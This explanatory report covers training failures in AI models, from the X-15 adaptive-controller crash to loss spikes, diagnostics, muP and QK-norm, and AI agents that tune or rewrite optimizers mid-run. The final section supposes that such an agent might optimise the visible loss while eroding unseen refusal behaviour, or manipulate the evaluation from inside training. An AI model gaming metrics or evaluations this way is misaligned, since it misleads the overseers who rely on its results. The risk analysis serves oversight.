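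Still, the system had served well overall. It flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the last flight second by second. One minute after launch, an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to produce electrical arcs, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and Adams lost the automatic damping of pitch and roll for a time. The aircraft drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to the right at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and his later control movements suggest he read it as if it were in the normal mode. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape", but it had no display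 of his heading.

About half a minute later, Adams reported a spin. He recovered, and according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, he was then high enough to have a good chance of levelling out and landing. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 began its oscillation. It could not reduce the gain as the air thickened, and the aircraft pitched up and down with forces of more than 15 g. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

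The electrical fault started the sequence, the uncorrected heading led to the spin, and the controller destroyed an aircraft that Adams might still have saved. No investigation has quantified these contributions, and the investigators differ about the pilot's share. The original accident board said that Adams let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread a display and possibly had vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the aircraft's design and on ground control. They found no sign that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the planned manoeuvres, and concluded that he could very likely have recovered if ground control had called off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think that he forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

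In their 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a simulation to test whether the fault and the controller could have caused the accident by themselves. They reconstructed the MH-96 controller and modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the control surface on one side. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, entered a spin and developed the oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking that came before the drift, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did.

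The simulation shows that such a fault could have caused the crash without any mistake by the pilot, but not that it did, because the team assumed the 80% figure and had no flight recordings of the crash. With a modern adaptive controller, designed to stay stable when the control surfaces reach their limits, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault. Dydek and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such a controller would have made all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safe, because it would not have corrected a misread display or alerted ground control that the aircraft was flying sideways. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious and examines how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics "might have led to the instability and resulting crash".

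## How do engineers notice and diagnose a learning failure?

Engineers usually notice a learning failure when a number they record during training leaves its normal range. Gradients and weight changes often become abnormal first, followed by logits, the loss and finally the model's test scores, though some failures barely affect these numbers until late in training. To find the cause, engineers return to a checkpoint, change one thing and train again. Some failed runs turn out to have software or data faults.

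### Gradient size and update size

The gradient norm combines the gradients of all the weights into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. When the open-source project Marin trained a model with 32 billion weights, the norm was usually about 0.2. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, it passed the clipping limit of 1.0 on 1.5% of steps in the first phase of training and 0.5% in the second. A long rise in the norm doesn't necessarily mean trouble. In the *K2-V2* run, it drifted up until about halfway through training and then fell.

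*K2-Horizon* tested whether the gradient norm predicts loss spikes and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. In the first phase, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 for each standard deviation the norm was above normal during those steps. But spikes were rare, with 83 in the 210,000 steps on the path to the final model, or about one every 2,500 steps. Even when the norm was two standard deviations above normal, the chance that a spike would start at a given step was therefore only about 1 in 700. An engineer who stopped the run at every such warning would nearly always stop a healthy run.

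Update size is how far a step moves the weights, preferably measured relative to their current size. A weight of 0.02 that changes by 0.00002 has moved by 0.1%. Update size includes the effect of Adam's division, which the gradient norm leaves out.

In Marin's run, unusually large updates always came before the loss spikes and the jumps in the gradient norm. This fits the explanation by Bai and colleagues, whose spike predictor also accounts for Adam's division. Marin called an update unusual if it was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. If update sizes follow a bell curve, about one healthy step in 44 meets that definition, so this signal also produces many false alarms.

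Updates can be a normal size even when something is wrong with them. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately discarded digits during the gradient calculation for attention in a model with 8 billion weights. At step 15,000, the updates to the attention weights were 104% of their size in a normal run, but their stable rank was only 51% of normal. Stable rank roughly counts the directions in which an update is strong, so an update with equal strength in four directions has a stable rank of 4.

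At that point the loss and the gradient norm were still falling, and the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning was still improving. The loss did not start rising until near step 19,000, so the stable rank gave about 4,000 steps of warning. Healthy updates can also have a low stable rank, but Huang and colleagues could recognise the warning because they had an undamaged run to compare with. A company training one very large model has no second run for comparison.

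### Logit size

Engineers watch two kinds of logit in a language model: output logits, which score the possible next tokens, and attention logits, which score how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. If two earlier tokens have attention logits of 0 and 20, the second gets almost all the attention. Later training can hardly change this balance because the gradient is close to zero.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, 2023) reproduced the growth of both kinds of logit in small models by training them at high learning rates. Engineers can therefore look for the problem using little compute before a large run. Attention logits are harder to observe during the large run because the fast software that computes attention never stores all of them. To find the largest one, engineers have to modify that software or repeat the calculation.

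A large logit does not necessarily mean that a run is failing. Chen and colleagues' 32-bit runs had large logits and remained stable. The team therefore measured the rounding error directly. At regular intervals, they recalculated the output logits in 32 bits from the same internal signals and compared them with the 16-bit logits the model was using.

Mixture-of-experts models have a third set of scores that determine which sub-networks process a token. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly these scores spread a token's probability over the sub-networks. In working open models, the average ranged from about 49% to 94% of the maximum, so a low value alone doesn't indicate a fault. A fall that doesn't reverse is more worrying. In Huang and colleagues' own model, the spread fell early at several learning rates, then recovered in several of the runs that used a penalty for uneven loads. At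 the highest rate, 0.05, it stayed low despite the penalty.

### Training loss and held-out loss

A loss monitor has to distinguish a spike from ordinary noise. *K2-Horizon* uses this score:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median distance from the recent median)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation, and medians keep a few extreme steps from distorting the baseline. The team counts a spike when z passes 5. In the narrow spike described earlier, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 and z was about 15, so each unit of z was about 0.012 in loss and the threshold was a loss of about 0.95.

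Restarting a run for every such spike would waste time, so the automatic monitor used a stricter rule. It checked the recent losses every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a checkpoint only if the loss was above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and above 1.2 for at least one of them. The 151-step spike would have triggered a restart, but the narrow spike would not. A looser rule, with limits of 0.95 and 0.99 over five steps, alerted the engineers without restarting the run.

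Fixed limits like these stop working when the data change, and engineers then have to choose new ones. In the second phase, a new mix of training text raised the normal loss to about 1, which would have set off the looser rule much of the time.

An engineer can also compare a model's whole loss curve with those of other models. *K2-Horizon* divided each model's loss by its final value and found that four models with 3.7 to 36 billion weights followed nearly the same curve. Engineers had to return one of them, the 7-billion-weight model, to an earlier checkpoint 43 times, so a normal overall curve can hide a good deal of instability. The comparison is easier after training, because nobody knows the final loss until then.

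Held-out loss helps engineers tell damage to the model from a change in the training data. Near step 190,000 of Marin's run, the training loss moved to a different level and stayed there, while the held-out loss remained stable. If the weights had been damaged, both should have risen. But held-out text usually resembles the training text, so a stable loss on it is little evidence of how the model will handle kinds of requests that appear in neither.

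### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests examine how the model handles particular tasks or requests. They can reveal changes that the loss averages away, but they usually come last because engineers run them only on some checkpoints. Besides the drop in the 3.7-billion-weight model's scores described earlier, *K2-Horizon* reports brief falls in the largest model's reasoning and programming scores during its last stage of training on long texts. The loss did not change noticeably either time, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint.

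Fixed tests cover only what their designers thought of. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recommends that engineers also talk to intermediate versions of a model. When the company's engineers did this with SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, they found a fault that the test scores had not revealed. Their data-processing software had deleted all the system messages, which tell a chatbot how to behave throughout a conversation.

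Reinforcement learning has another early signal, the difference between the probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to the same text. In an experiment in *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), this difference grew noticeably while the gradient norm and entropy still looked normal. The disturbance was deliberate, so these signals may change in a different order in an accidental failure.

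### Tests that separate causes

None of these signals identifies a cause by itself. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) also calls such single-number measurements ambiguous as early predictors. Engineers therefore need experiments whose results differ depending on the cause.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test and what it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The loss spikes at the same step after every restart | A bad batch, or a fragile state of the model and optimizer | Replay the same data from an earlier checkpoint. If the run passes, the batch alone was not the cause. |
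| The loss keeps spiking on different data | A learning rate that is too high, or an unstable design | Halve the learning rate and train for at least twice as many steps. If the spikes stop, the rate contributed. |
| The loss creeps upwards late in training and the logits are large | Rounding errors | Raise the precision of the output layer. If the rise stops, rounding contributed. |
| One run fails and a similar one succeeds | Chance, or a difference in settings | Repeat both with several random seeds. If failures follow the settings, chance is an unlikely explanation. |
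| A failure disappears on an exact replay | A hardware fault, or tiny differences in arithmetic | Swap the hardware, then return to the original machines. If only those fail repeatedly, suspect them. |
| Training loss shifts but held-out loss does not | A change in the data or their order | Inspect and reshuffle the data. If the shift disappears, the order was at fault. |

A replay is informative only if it repeats the original conditions. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) states in its training material that the same seed, data files and mixing proportions must produce the same batch on every machine and in every run. Otherwise, a replay may succeed only because it used different data.

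Halving the learning rate can postpone a failure without preventing it. If a problem builds up in proportion to the learning rate and the number of steps, a failure at step 10,000 moves to about step 20,000, and an engineer who stops at step 15,000 will think the lower rate has solved it. Even if a lower rate does prevent the failure, that doesn't prove the rate was the only cause. In the chemistry models of Wadell and colleagues, a much lower rate prevented the jumps, but smaller batches also made them happen earlier.

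Changing the seed usually gives the model different starting weights, a different order of data, or both. The training report *Loss Spikes with NoPE Positional Embedding* describes models with about 1 billion weights that had no information about the position of each word. Their loss spiked and did not recover. With a new seed, it spiked again in about the same region, while models with even a little position information were much more stable. This suggests that the design was a more likely cause than an unlucky seed.

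One successful rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. If half of all runs fail by chance, a useless fix will appear to work in a single rerun half the time, but in five reruns out of five only about 3% of the time. However, few organisations can afford to repeat a very large run five times.

### Diagnosing Marin's loss spikes

Marin's 32-billion-weight model is a useful example because the team published its failed attempts as well as the one that worked. The team trained the model with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 0.0007, on about 34 million tokens per step. From early on, the loss spiked more often than it had in Marin's earlier 8-billion-weight model, but it recovered quickly. Some people told the team that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes were acceptable.

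The engineers first looked at the gradients. Norms well above the usual 0.2 often preceded a spike. But the clipping limit was 1.0, so a gradient four times the normal size passed through unchanged. They lowered the limit to 0.2 and, when that failed, tried other remedies.

| Training step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Lower the gradient limit from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limit unusually large updates | Spikes continued, but may have been milder |
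| Before 80,000 | Skip steps with unusually large updates | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Restart with a rebuilt record of recent updates | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| 80,000 | Replace AdamW with Muon, another optimizer | Spikes came slightly later, then the loss kept climbing |
| 80,000 | Add QK-Norm to the attention layers | Spikes stopped |

Around step 80,000, the loss spiked slightly and did not return to its earlier level, so waiting was no longer enough. The evidence was slightly unclear because the engineers had accidentally switched off the limit on large updates between about steps 74,000 and 80,000. But when they restarted training with rebuilt records and the limit on, the spikes still came back, which suggested that the problem lay in the model's weights or design.

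The Muon test also failed, which suggests that AdamW was not the only cause. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the engineers used a higher learning rate of 0.002 and had not tuned Muon for this model.

Hardware was an unlikely cause of the persistent spikes. The run had moved to older chips at step 21,010, but the spikes appeared around step 70,000, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), and later stopped on the same chips.

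QK-Norm rescales the two lists of numbers that attention multiplies to produce each logit. Without it, doubling the size of both lists makes the logit four times as large. The engineers kept the existing weights, added QK-Norm and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss was worse at first but caught up after about 200 to 300 steps (6.5 billion tokens by one of Marin's accounts, 10 billion by the other). The spikes did not return in the next 80,000 steps.

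Marin concluded that the instability came from the attention layers. The evidence is good, because limits on the updates and a different optimizer had failed, and the improvement lasted far longer than after the earlier restart. But none of Marin's listed attempts lowered the learning rate while leaving the design alone. Marin acknowledges that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without QK-Norm, so better-tuned settings might also have worked. A restart from step 80,000 at half the learning rate, without QK-Norm, would have helped test this.

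### Software and data faults

The later shift in Marin's training loss had nothing to do with the learning rate. To shuffle its data cheaply, the software calculated the position of the next example with a formula:

position = (a × x + b) mod N

Here x counts the examples already used, N is the number of examples, and a and b are fixed. With ten examples, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With a = 1 instead, the examples stay in their original order. When a is very small compared with N, neighbouring documents stay close together in training, and the loss changes as the run moves from one kind of text to another. Marin switched to a better shuffling method, and the shifts in loss disappeared.

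The same stage of training produced a very poor score on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics. With one standard question format, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model because the training data had accidentally included the test questions in a different format. Training on the answers would normally raise a score, but the model had apparently adapted so closely to the other format that it did badly on the standard one. With cleaner mathematics data and the new shuffle, the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. Because Marin changed both at once, the rise doesn't show how much the contamination had lowered the score.

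Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens because of a software bug. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model was doing worse than expected. Its layers were split across several chips, which all used the same random seed when each should have had its own, so two chips that each held half of a layer could start with identical random numbers. Changing the main seed would not have exposed the bug, because every chip would have received the same new one. The engineers fixed it by adding each chip's number to the main seed.

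Splitting layers across chips also caused trouble in reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *DTensor Tensor Parallel Accuracy Issue* describes large errors in token probabilities when engineers used this method to train a Qwen3 model. The symptom was the same mismatch between training and inference engines that Zhang and colleagues had controlled by lowering the learning rate. An engineer who sees this mismatch should compare the two engines on identical weights before changing the rate. If their outputs already differ greatly, the engineer should investigate the software first.

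Nobody appears to have published a count of failed runs by cause, so it is unclear how often the learning rate is responsible. Documented software and data faults are varied enough that engineers who blamed the learning rate by default would often be wrong.

### Late failures and untested behaviour

A run can look healthy for most of its length and still fail. The time-bomb spikes in Chen and colleagues' experiments appeared late in training, and Marin's run had processed more than 2 trillion tokens before its spikes became persistent. A stable trial run doesn't rule out a late failure, even if the trial model is larger. Marin's earlier test of a model with 70 billion weights, without QK-Norm, had been stable.

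A normal loss also doesn't rule out problems in behaviour that nobody tested. Some fine-tuned models, for example, began answering requests they had previously refused while their loss fell. Adding a test helps only if it is large enough. If a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of harmful requests, a random sample of 100 such requests has a 37% chance of producing no unsafe answer. With 300 requests, the chance is still about 5%.

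## What prevents these failures, and what is done when one happens?

Engineers prevent most learning failures by testing learning rates on small models and limiting how fast a large model's weights and logits can change. If a run fails anyway, they return to a checkpoint, change something and train again. Researchers have begun to let AI agents adjust or rewrite the optimizer during training, which can correct a bad learning rate but can also introduce new mistakes.

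### Choosing the learning rate

The simplest method is a sweep, in which engineers train the same model at several learning rates and keep the best one. *RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) did this for nine small training tasks, multiplying each task's original rate by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4. The original rate was the best of the five for only three tasks. For a network that solves the heat equation, a quarter of the original rate cut the average error from 0.378 to 0.008. These gains are somewhat overstated, because *RSI-Opt* chose each best rate using the same final score that it reported.

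With three random seeds per rate, each sweep took 15 runs, which is impractical for a very large model but feasible for a small one. Computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a model with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the data, needs about one ten-thousandth of the computation. Fifteen such runs use only about 0.15% as much computation as one large run. However, the best rate for a small model is often too high for a large one.

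One solution is to fit a scaling law, a curve that relates the best rate to the size of the model. If the best rates are 0.004 for 10 million weights, 0.002 for 100 million and 0.001 for 1 billion, the rate halves with each tenfold increase in size, and the curve predicts 0.00025 for 100 billion. Small errors grow when engineers extend the curve this far. A sweep that only tries rates a factor of 2 apart could report 0.001 for the 1-billion-weight model when the true best was 0.0014. Fitting the curve to the true value would give about 0.00046 for the largest model, nearly twice as much. By Bengio's rule of thumb, doubling the best rate can be enough to make training diverge.

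### muP

The maximal update parameterization, or muP, replaces the fitted curve with a formula. Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced it to keep the best learning rate the same as a network gets wider, meaning that each layer handles more numbers at once. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is

new rate = tuned rate × tuned width / new width

A learning rate of 0.01 tuned at a width of 256 becomes 0.000625 at a width of 4,096, because each neuron adds up contributions from all its inputs. Suppose every input has a size of 1 and Adam moves every weight by the full learning rate in the direction that raises the neuron's output. At a width of 256 and a rate of 0.01, one step raises the output by 2.56. At a width of 4,096, the same rate would raise it by almost 41, while 0.000625 raises it by 2.56 again.

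*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists Falcon and Cohere among the developers of openly documented language models that have used versions of muP. The evidence for other companies is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest muP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites one of the main papers on it.

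The formula assumes the contributions from all the inputs add up. This is true if a weight update comes from a single example, because the gradient is then a scaled copy of that example's input. An update from a large batch mixes many examples and matches each only loosely. When Kosson and colleagues trained Llama-style models of different widths, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, changing the weights by a given percentage changed the outputs by about the same percentage at every width, so wider models no longer needed smaller relative updates.

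Whether muP works after this point depends on weight decay. In AdamW, the size of each update relative to the weights eventually settles at a level proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay)

If muP divides the learning rate by 16 and the decay setting stays the same, the wide model's relative updates end up four times too small. Multiplying the decay setting by 16 prevents this by keeping the product of the two constant, an approach called independent weight decay. In tests that included a model with 1 billion weights, the best learning rate transferred well between widths with independent decay and poorly without it.

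The product of the learning rate and the weight decay also sets the memory horizon of the weights, which is 1,000 steps with a rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.1. After muP lowers the rate to 0.000625, the horizon becomes 16,000 steps if the decay setting stays the same. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, multiplies decay by the learning rate by default, so an engineer who applies muP there and leaves the decay setting alone makes the horizon 16 times longer, perhaps without realising it.

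This version of muP also adjusts only for width. In Wortsman's experiments, adding layers made models more sensitive to the learning rate than widening them did. muP kept the best rate steady as models got wider, but it didn't enlarge the range of rates that worked. No rule for width can reveal a failure that would develop only after the point where the test runs end.

### Large failures in small models

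In 2023, engineers knew of several failures that appeared in large transformers but not in small ones with the same settings, and few researchers had the resources to reproduce them. Wortsman and colleagues found that raising the learning rate produced two of these failures in small models. They trained models of many sizes at seven rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and measured how much worse the final loss was, on average, than at the best rate.

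In one failure, attention logits grew until training diverged, which other researchers had seen in an image model with 22 billion weights. In the other, the output logits drifted to very negative values late in training. The safeguards that engineers had used in large models also worked in the small ones, which is good evidence that the small and large models failed in the same way.

The team also used small models to predict trouble in larger ones. Every run whose largest attention logit passed about 10,000 diverged. The team fitted a curve to the largest logits in smaller models and predicted from it that a model with 4.8 billion weights would pass this limit at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model, and it diverged. To check that large logits do harm by themselves, they forced the logits to chosen sizes in a model with 10 million weights. The loss got worse at around 1,000, and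 at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or other hidden layers.

The study also provides some missing evidence in the dispute over epsilon, the small constant in Adam's divisor. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about as small as the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸. In the 4.8-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering epsilon to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ led to divergence. This supports Molybog and colleagues' proposal to lower epsilon, at least at this very high learning rate. The result doesn't rule out using a much larger epsilon of 0.1, which stopped spikes in other experiments.

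Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but not sudden spikes. Later research has explained some of the causes. Chen and colleagues traced late failures to rounding in the output layer and found a fix, and Kosson and colleagues explained why independent weight decay had worked so well in the 2023 tests.

### Limits on the size of a step

Warm-up starts training at a very low learning rate and raises it gradually. In Wortsman's standard setup, the rate rose linearly over the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps, so with a peak of 0.3, the rate at step 50 was 0.003. Small early steps let the curvature fall before the rate reaches its peak. With a longer warm-up, the final loss depended less on the chosen rate, and the largest models could train at 0.3 only with a long warm-up. A 5,000-step warm-up gives up the equivalent of only 2,500 full-rate steps, or 2.5% of that run.

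Kosson and colleagues think muP mainly acts as a hidden warm-up, because it makes a wide model's early updates smaller and weight decay later cancels the effect. They could get most of its benefit with a stronger ordinary warm-up.

Decay lowers the rate again later in training. At a constant rate, random differences between batches keep pushing the weights away from their best values. On a bowl-shaped loss with a curvature of 1 and gradient noise of size 1, the average loss settles at about 0.026 with a rate of 0.1 and at about 0.0025 with a rate of 0.01. The original recipe for the heat-equation network kept its rate constant, and its final errors ranged from 0.008 to 0.73 across five seeds. Lu and colleagues attribute this spread to the constant rate. However, if the rate falls too early, the model stops learning before it should.

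Gradient clipping limits the gradient norm. If the limit is 1 and a batch produces a norm of 50, the software multiplies every gradient by 0.02, which keeps the direction the same. With plain gradient descent, the step shrinks by the same factor. Adam divides by the size of recent gradients, which cancels any constant change of scale, so clipping every batch by the same factor would have almost no effect. Clipping helps Adam when one batch has much larger gradients than the batches before it.

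Clipping does nothing about gradients that have become too small, which set off the Adam spikes described earlier. A lower beta2 protects better against those spikes. Clipping also doesn't stop the slow growth of logits. Wortsman and colleagues clipped gradients at a norm of 1 in their standard setup, and many runs still diverged. They did not compare these with unclipped runs, so the experiments don't show how much clipping helped.

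Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit. Output logits drifted in models of every size trained without it, and adding it reduced the drift in the larger ones. Weight decay also affects the speed of learning. The size of updates relative to the weights depends on the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay setting, so quadrupling the decay setting eventually doubles the relative size of updates. Raising weight decay to stabilize a run may therefore make it less stable.

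### Limits on logits

QK-norm, which ended the loss spikes in Marin's run, puts a ceiling on attention logits. An attention logit is

query · key / √d

where the query and the key are the two lists that QK-norm rescales and d is the number of entries in each. After rescaling, each list has a length of √d, so apart from any learnable scale the logit can't exceed √d. For lists of 128 numbers the maximum is about 11, far below the 10,000 at which runs diverged. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained successfully at a rate of 0.3. Without it, the highest workable rate fell as models grew. Even with QK-norm, larger models remained more sensitive to the learning rate than smaller ones.

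z-loss limits the output logits by adding a penalty to the loss:

z-loss = 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, and a model divides each exponential by Z to get a probability. If every logit falls by 1,000, the probabilities and the ordinary loss stay the same. But log Z also falls by 1,000, so if it started near zero, the z-loss penalty rises to about 100. A drift of 10 adds only 0.01. In Wortsman's tests, z-loss prevented the drift from ruining training.

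The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a different limit for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights that it released in 2025. It trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a matrix of weights about equally strong in every direction. In Moonshot's experiments, attention logits grew out of control more often with Muon than with AdamW. QK-norm was impractical because Kimi K2's attention layers don't compute full keys when the model is in use.

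Moonshot instead checked the largest logit in each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, after every step. If the largest logit S was above 100, the software multiplied the head's query and key weights by

√(100 / S)

If the largest logit is 400, the method halves both sets of weights, and the same text then produces a logit of 100. Unlike gradient clipping, this method changes the weights themselves. It does not change a head whose logits stay below the limit. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, but it did not report a full-size run without the limit for comparison, so it is unclear how many spikes the method prevented.

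Limits on weights and logits don't preserve everything a model has learned. Fine-tuning needs separate safeguards to preserve refusals, and reinforcement learning needs limits on how far the policy moves.

### Repairing a failed run

When the loss rises and stays high, engineers stop the run and load a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. If they save one every 1,000 steps, the latest is 500 steps old on average. They may need an older one, however, because the cause can build up before the loss rises. In the wide spike in *K2-Horizon*, going back to step 82,001 meant repeating more than 2,500 steps.

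A useful checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer's averages, and the current position in both the data and the learning-rate schedule. For a model with 100 billion weights, the weights and Adam's two averages take up about 1.2 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, so saving very often uses a lot of storage. Leaving out the averages saves two thirds of that space but makes the restart rougher. At the first step, Adam's corrected averages then come from a single batch, and nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient. Engineers can reduce these initial jumps with another warm-up.

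Next, they decide what to change. Each choice costs something in addition to the repeated steps.

| Change after returning to the checkpoint | Additional cost | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | The same data and settings may lead to the same failure. |
| Skip the data near the failure | The model never learns from the skipped text. | The batch may have been only a trigger. |
| Lower the learning rate | The model learns more slowly from then on. | A problem that builds up gradually may only come later. |
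| Return to a much earlier checkpoint | More steps to repeat | The run may become fragile again. |
| Add a guard such as QK-norm | Engineering work and a temporary rise in the loss | The problem may lie in another part of the network. |

At Marin's 34 million tokens per step, skipping 200 steps would discard 6.8 billion tokens. That is a small share of a run on trillions of tokens, so skipping does little harm if the discarded text isn't rare or especially useful. Lowering the learning rate usually does more harm. Halving a constant rate for the last 40% of the steps reduces the sum of the learning rates over the run by 20%. As with muP, the memory horizon of the weights also grows unless the engineers raise the decay setting.

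After the restart, engineers compare the new run with the failed one over the same steps. If they lowered the rate, an early improvement is poor evidence that the model is healthier. On the noisy bowl, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the average loss by about 90%, but only because the weights jump around less. The notes on optimization that AI agents compiled in *RSI-Opt* include the same warning against mistaking a drop in loss after a rate cut for lasting progress.

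A better comparison is to start two runs from the same checkpoint, one with the change and one without, and continue both past the point of failure. This doubles the computation for that stretch. Engineers should also compare held-out loss and behaviour, since a run can return to its old loss without the model regaining every ability.

### Letting a language model adjust the settings

Some researchers have tried to automate these decisions. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a test that began with a learning rate set deliberately too high, at 0.005, with no schedule to lower it. At every step, OpenAI's o4-mini model read a summary of the recent losses and chose to double, halve or keep the rate. It lowered the rate in time for training to recover.

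Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, gave a language model more settings to control but restricted each one to a fixed range and a maximum change per decision. Ordinary software rejected any change outside these limits. They tested the system on a simulated robot arm that learned with PPO to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In one test, the policy's learning rate was ten times the healthy value and other settings encouraged recklessness. In the other, the rate was a tenth of the healthy value and other settings encouraged too much caution.

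The language model's changes raised the arm's success rate in final trials from 12% to 76% with the reckless settings, and from 41% to 71% with the cautious ones. With the healthy settings, the arm succeeded in 70% of trials. The experiments were small, and the researchers had created the faults. Rao and Advani acknowledge that a simple controller would probably be more reliable for a fault that engineers already know how to recognise and correct.

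The language model could also trigger a rollback. This restored the earlier weights and optimizer averages but kept the newer settings, so that training would not resume with those that might have caused the failure. The model used rollback only once in the six robot runs, so the study provides little evidence about how well automatic rollback works.

The controller needed a record of its earlier decisions and their results. When the researchers hid that record, it changed the settings at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the record. It repeatedly reduced exploration and raised the penalty for collisions before its previous changes had taken effect. That run ended with 66% success, but it was only one run.

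### Reactive Optimizers

*Reactive Optimizers*, an October 2026 article by Bai, Liang and colleagues, describes OPAL, a system in which an AI agent rewrites the optimizer's program during a single training run. The agent reads measurements from the run and can write a different update rule for each group of weights. The reported runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The team trained a language model with 162 million weights in settings where nobody had tuned a recipe, such as Chinese, Thai and Kyrgyz text. OPAL matched or beat the best of five established recipes each time. It also improved two image generators. For one, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones fell from 2.18 to 1.83.

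A test on Amharic text shows where some of the gain can come from. The score is the number of bits the model needs per sentence of new text, and lower is better.

| Training method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe with the best learning rate from a sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from that improved recipe | 80.73 |

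Choosing a better fixed learning rate improved the score slightly more than OPAL did from the same starting point. When OPAL started from the better rate, it gained only another 0.16 bits. In this case, the standard recipe's main fault was apparently its learning rate. OPAL corrected most of that fault in one run, whereas a sweep takes several, so OPAL could still be useful to someone who can do only one run.

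Lu and colleagues tested an agent similar to OPAL on their nine tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, it raised the accuracy of an image classifier from 55.8% to 62.6%. With GPT-5.5, it raised the error of a network that solves Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, from 0.041 to 0.141. So the benefit depended on both the language model in control and the task.

Their own system also carries notes and optimizer code from one run to the next. This improved the average results on the three tasks used to develop it, but results on new tasks were mixed. One optimizer from the code library, used without changes, reduced the image classifier's accuracy from 56% to 35%. In another test on Burgers' equation, the error was 0.0015 with all 20 of an agent's decisions. When only the agent's first change was made and kept for the rest of the run, the error was 0.055, worse than with the original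 recipe. An agent that stopped working partway through a run could therefore leave it with a higher error than if no agent had been used.

Agents without notes from earlier runs read between 5.6 and 8.9 million tokens per run on average, much of it repeated text. Training also stopped while the agents made decisions. This delay matters little on a single chip, but 20 five-minute pauses on 1,000 chips would waste almost 1,700 chip-hours. Lu and colleagues used one chip per run and did not test longer training on several chips.

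The agent itself may now introduce a bad learning rate or memory parameter halfway through a healthy run. Lu and colleagues' system gives each new update rule a short trial and withdraws it if the program produces an error. A rule that runs without errors but trains badly can pass. If an agent mistakenly set beta2 to 0.9999 instead of 0.999, the memory horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. A short trial would probably look normal, and a spike could come thousands of steps later.

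The agent may also improve the measurements it can see while worsening behaviour it can't. During fine-tuning on harmless examples, a higher learning rate can lower the loss faster but also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. An agent that saw only the loss would have reason to raise the rate.

The agent's code is a further risk because it runs inside the training process and can change the weights directly. Lu and colleagues block some operations but acknowledge that their checks can't rule out every way of manipulating the evaluation. Limits like Rao and Advani's reduce this risk, but they also prevent repairs that nobody planned for. For example, an agent that writes its own update rules could invent Moonshot's limit on attention logits, but a controller that can change only listed settings could not.

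This kind of failure would also be harder to diagnose. Engineers normally rerun training with one change, but an agent may make different decisions the second time. To repeat the original run, they would need to save every version of the optimizer and the step at which it took effect, then replay those versions without the agent.
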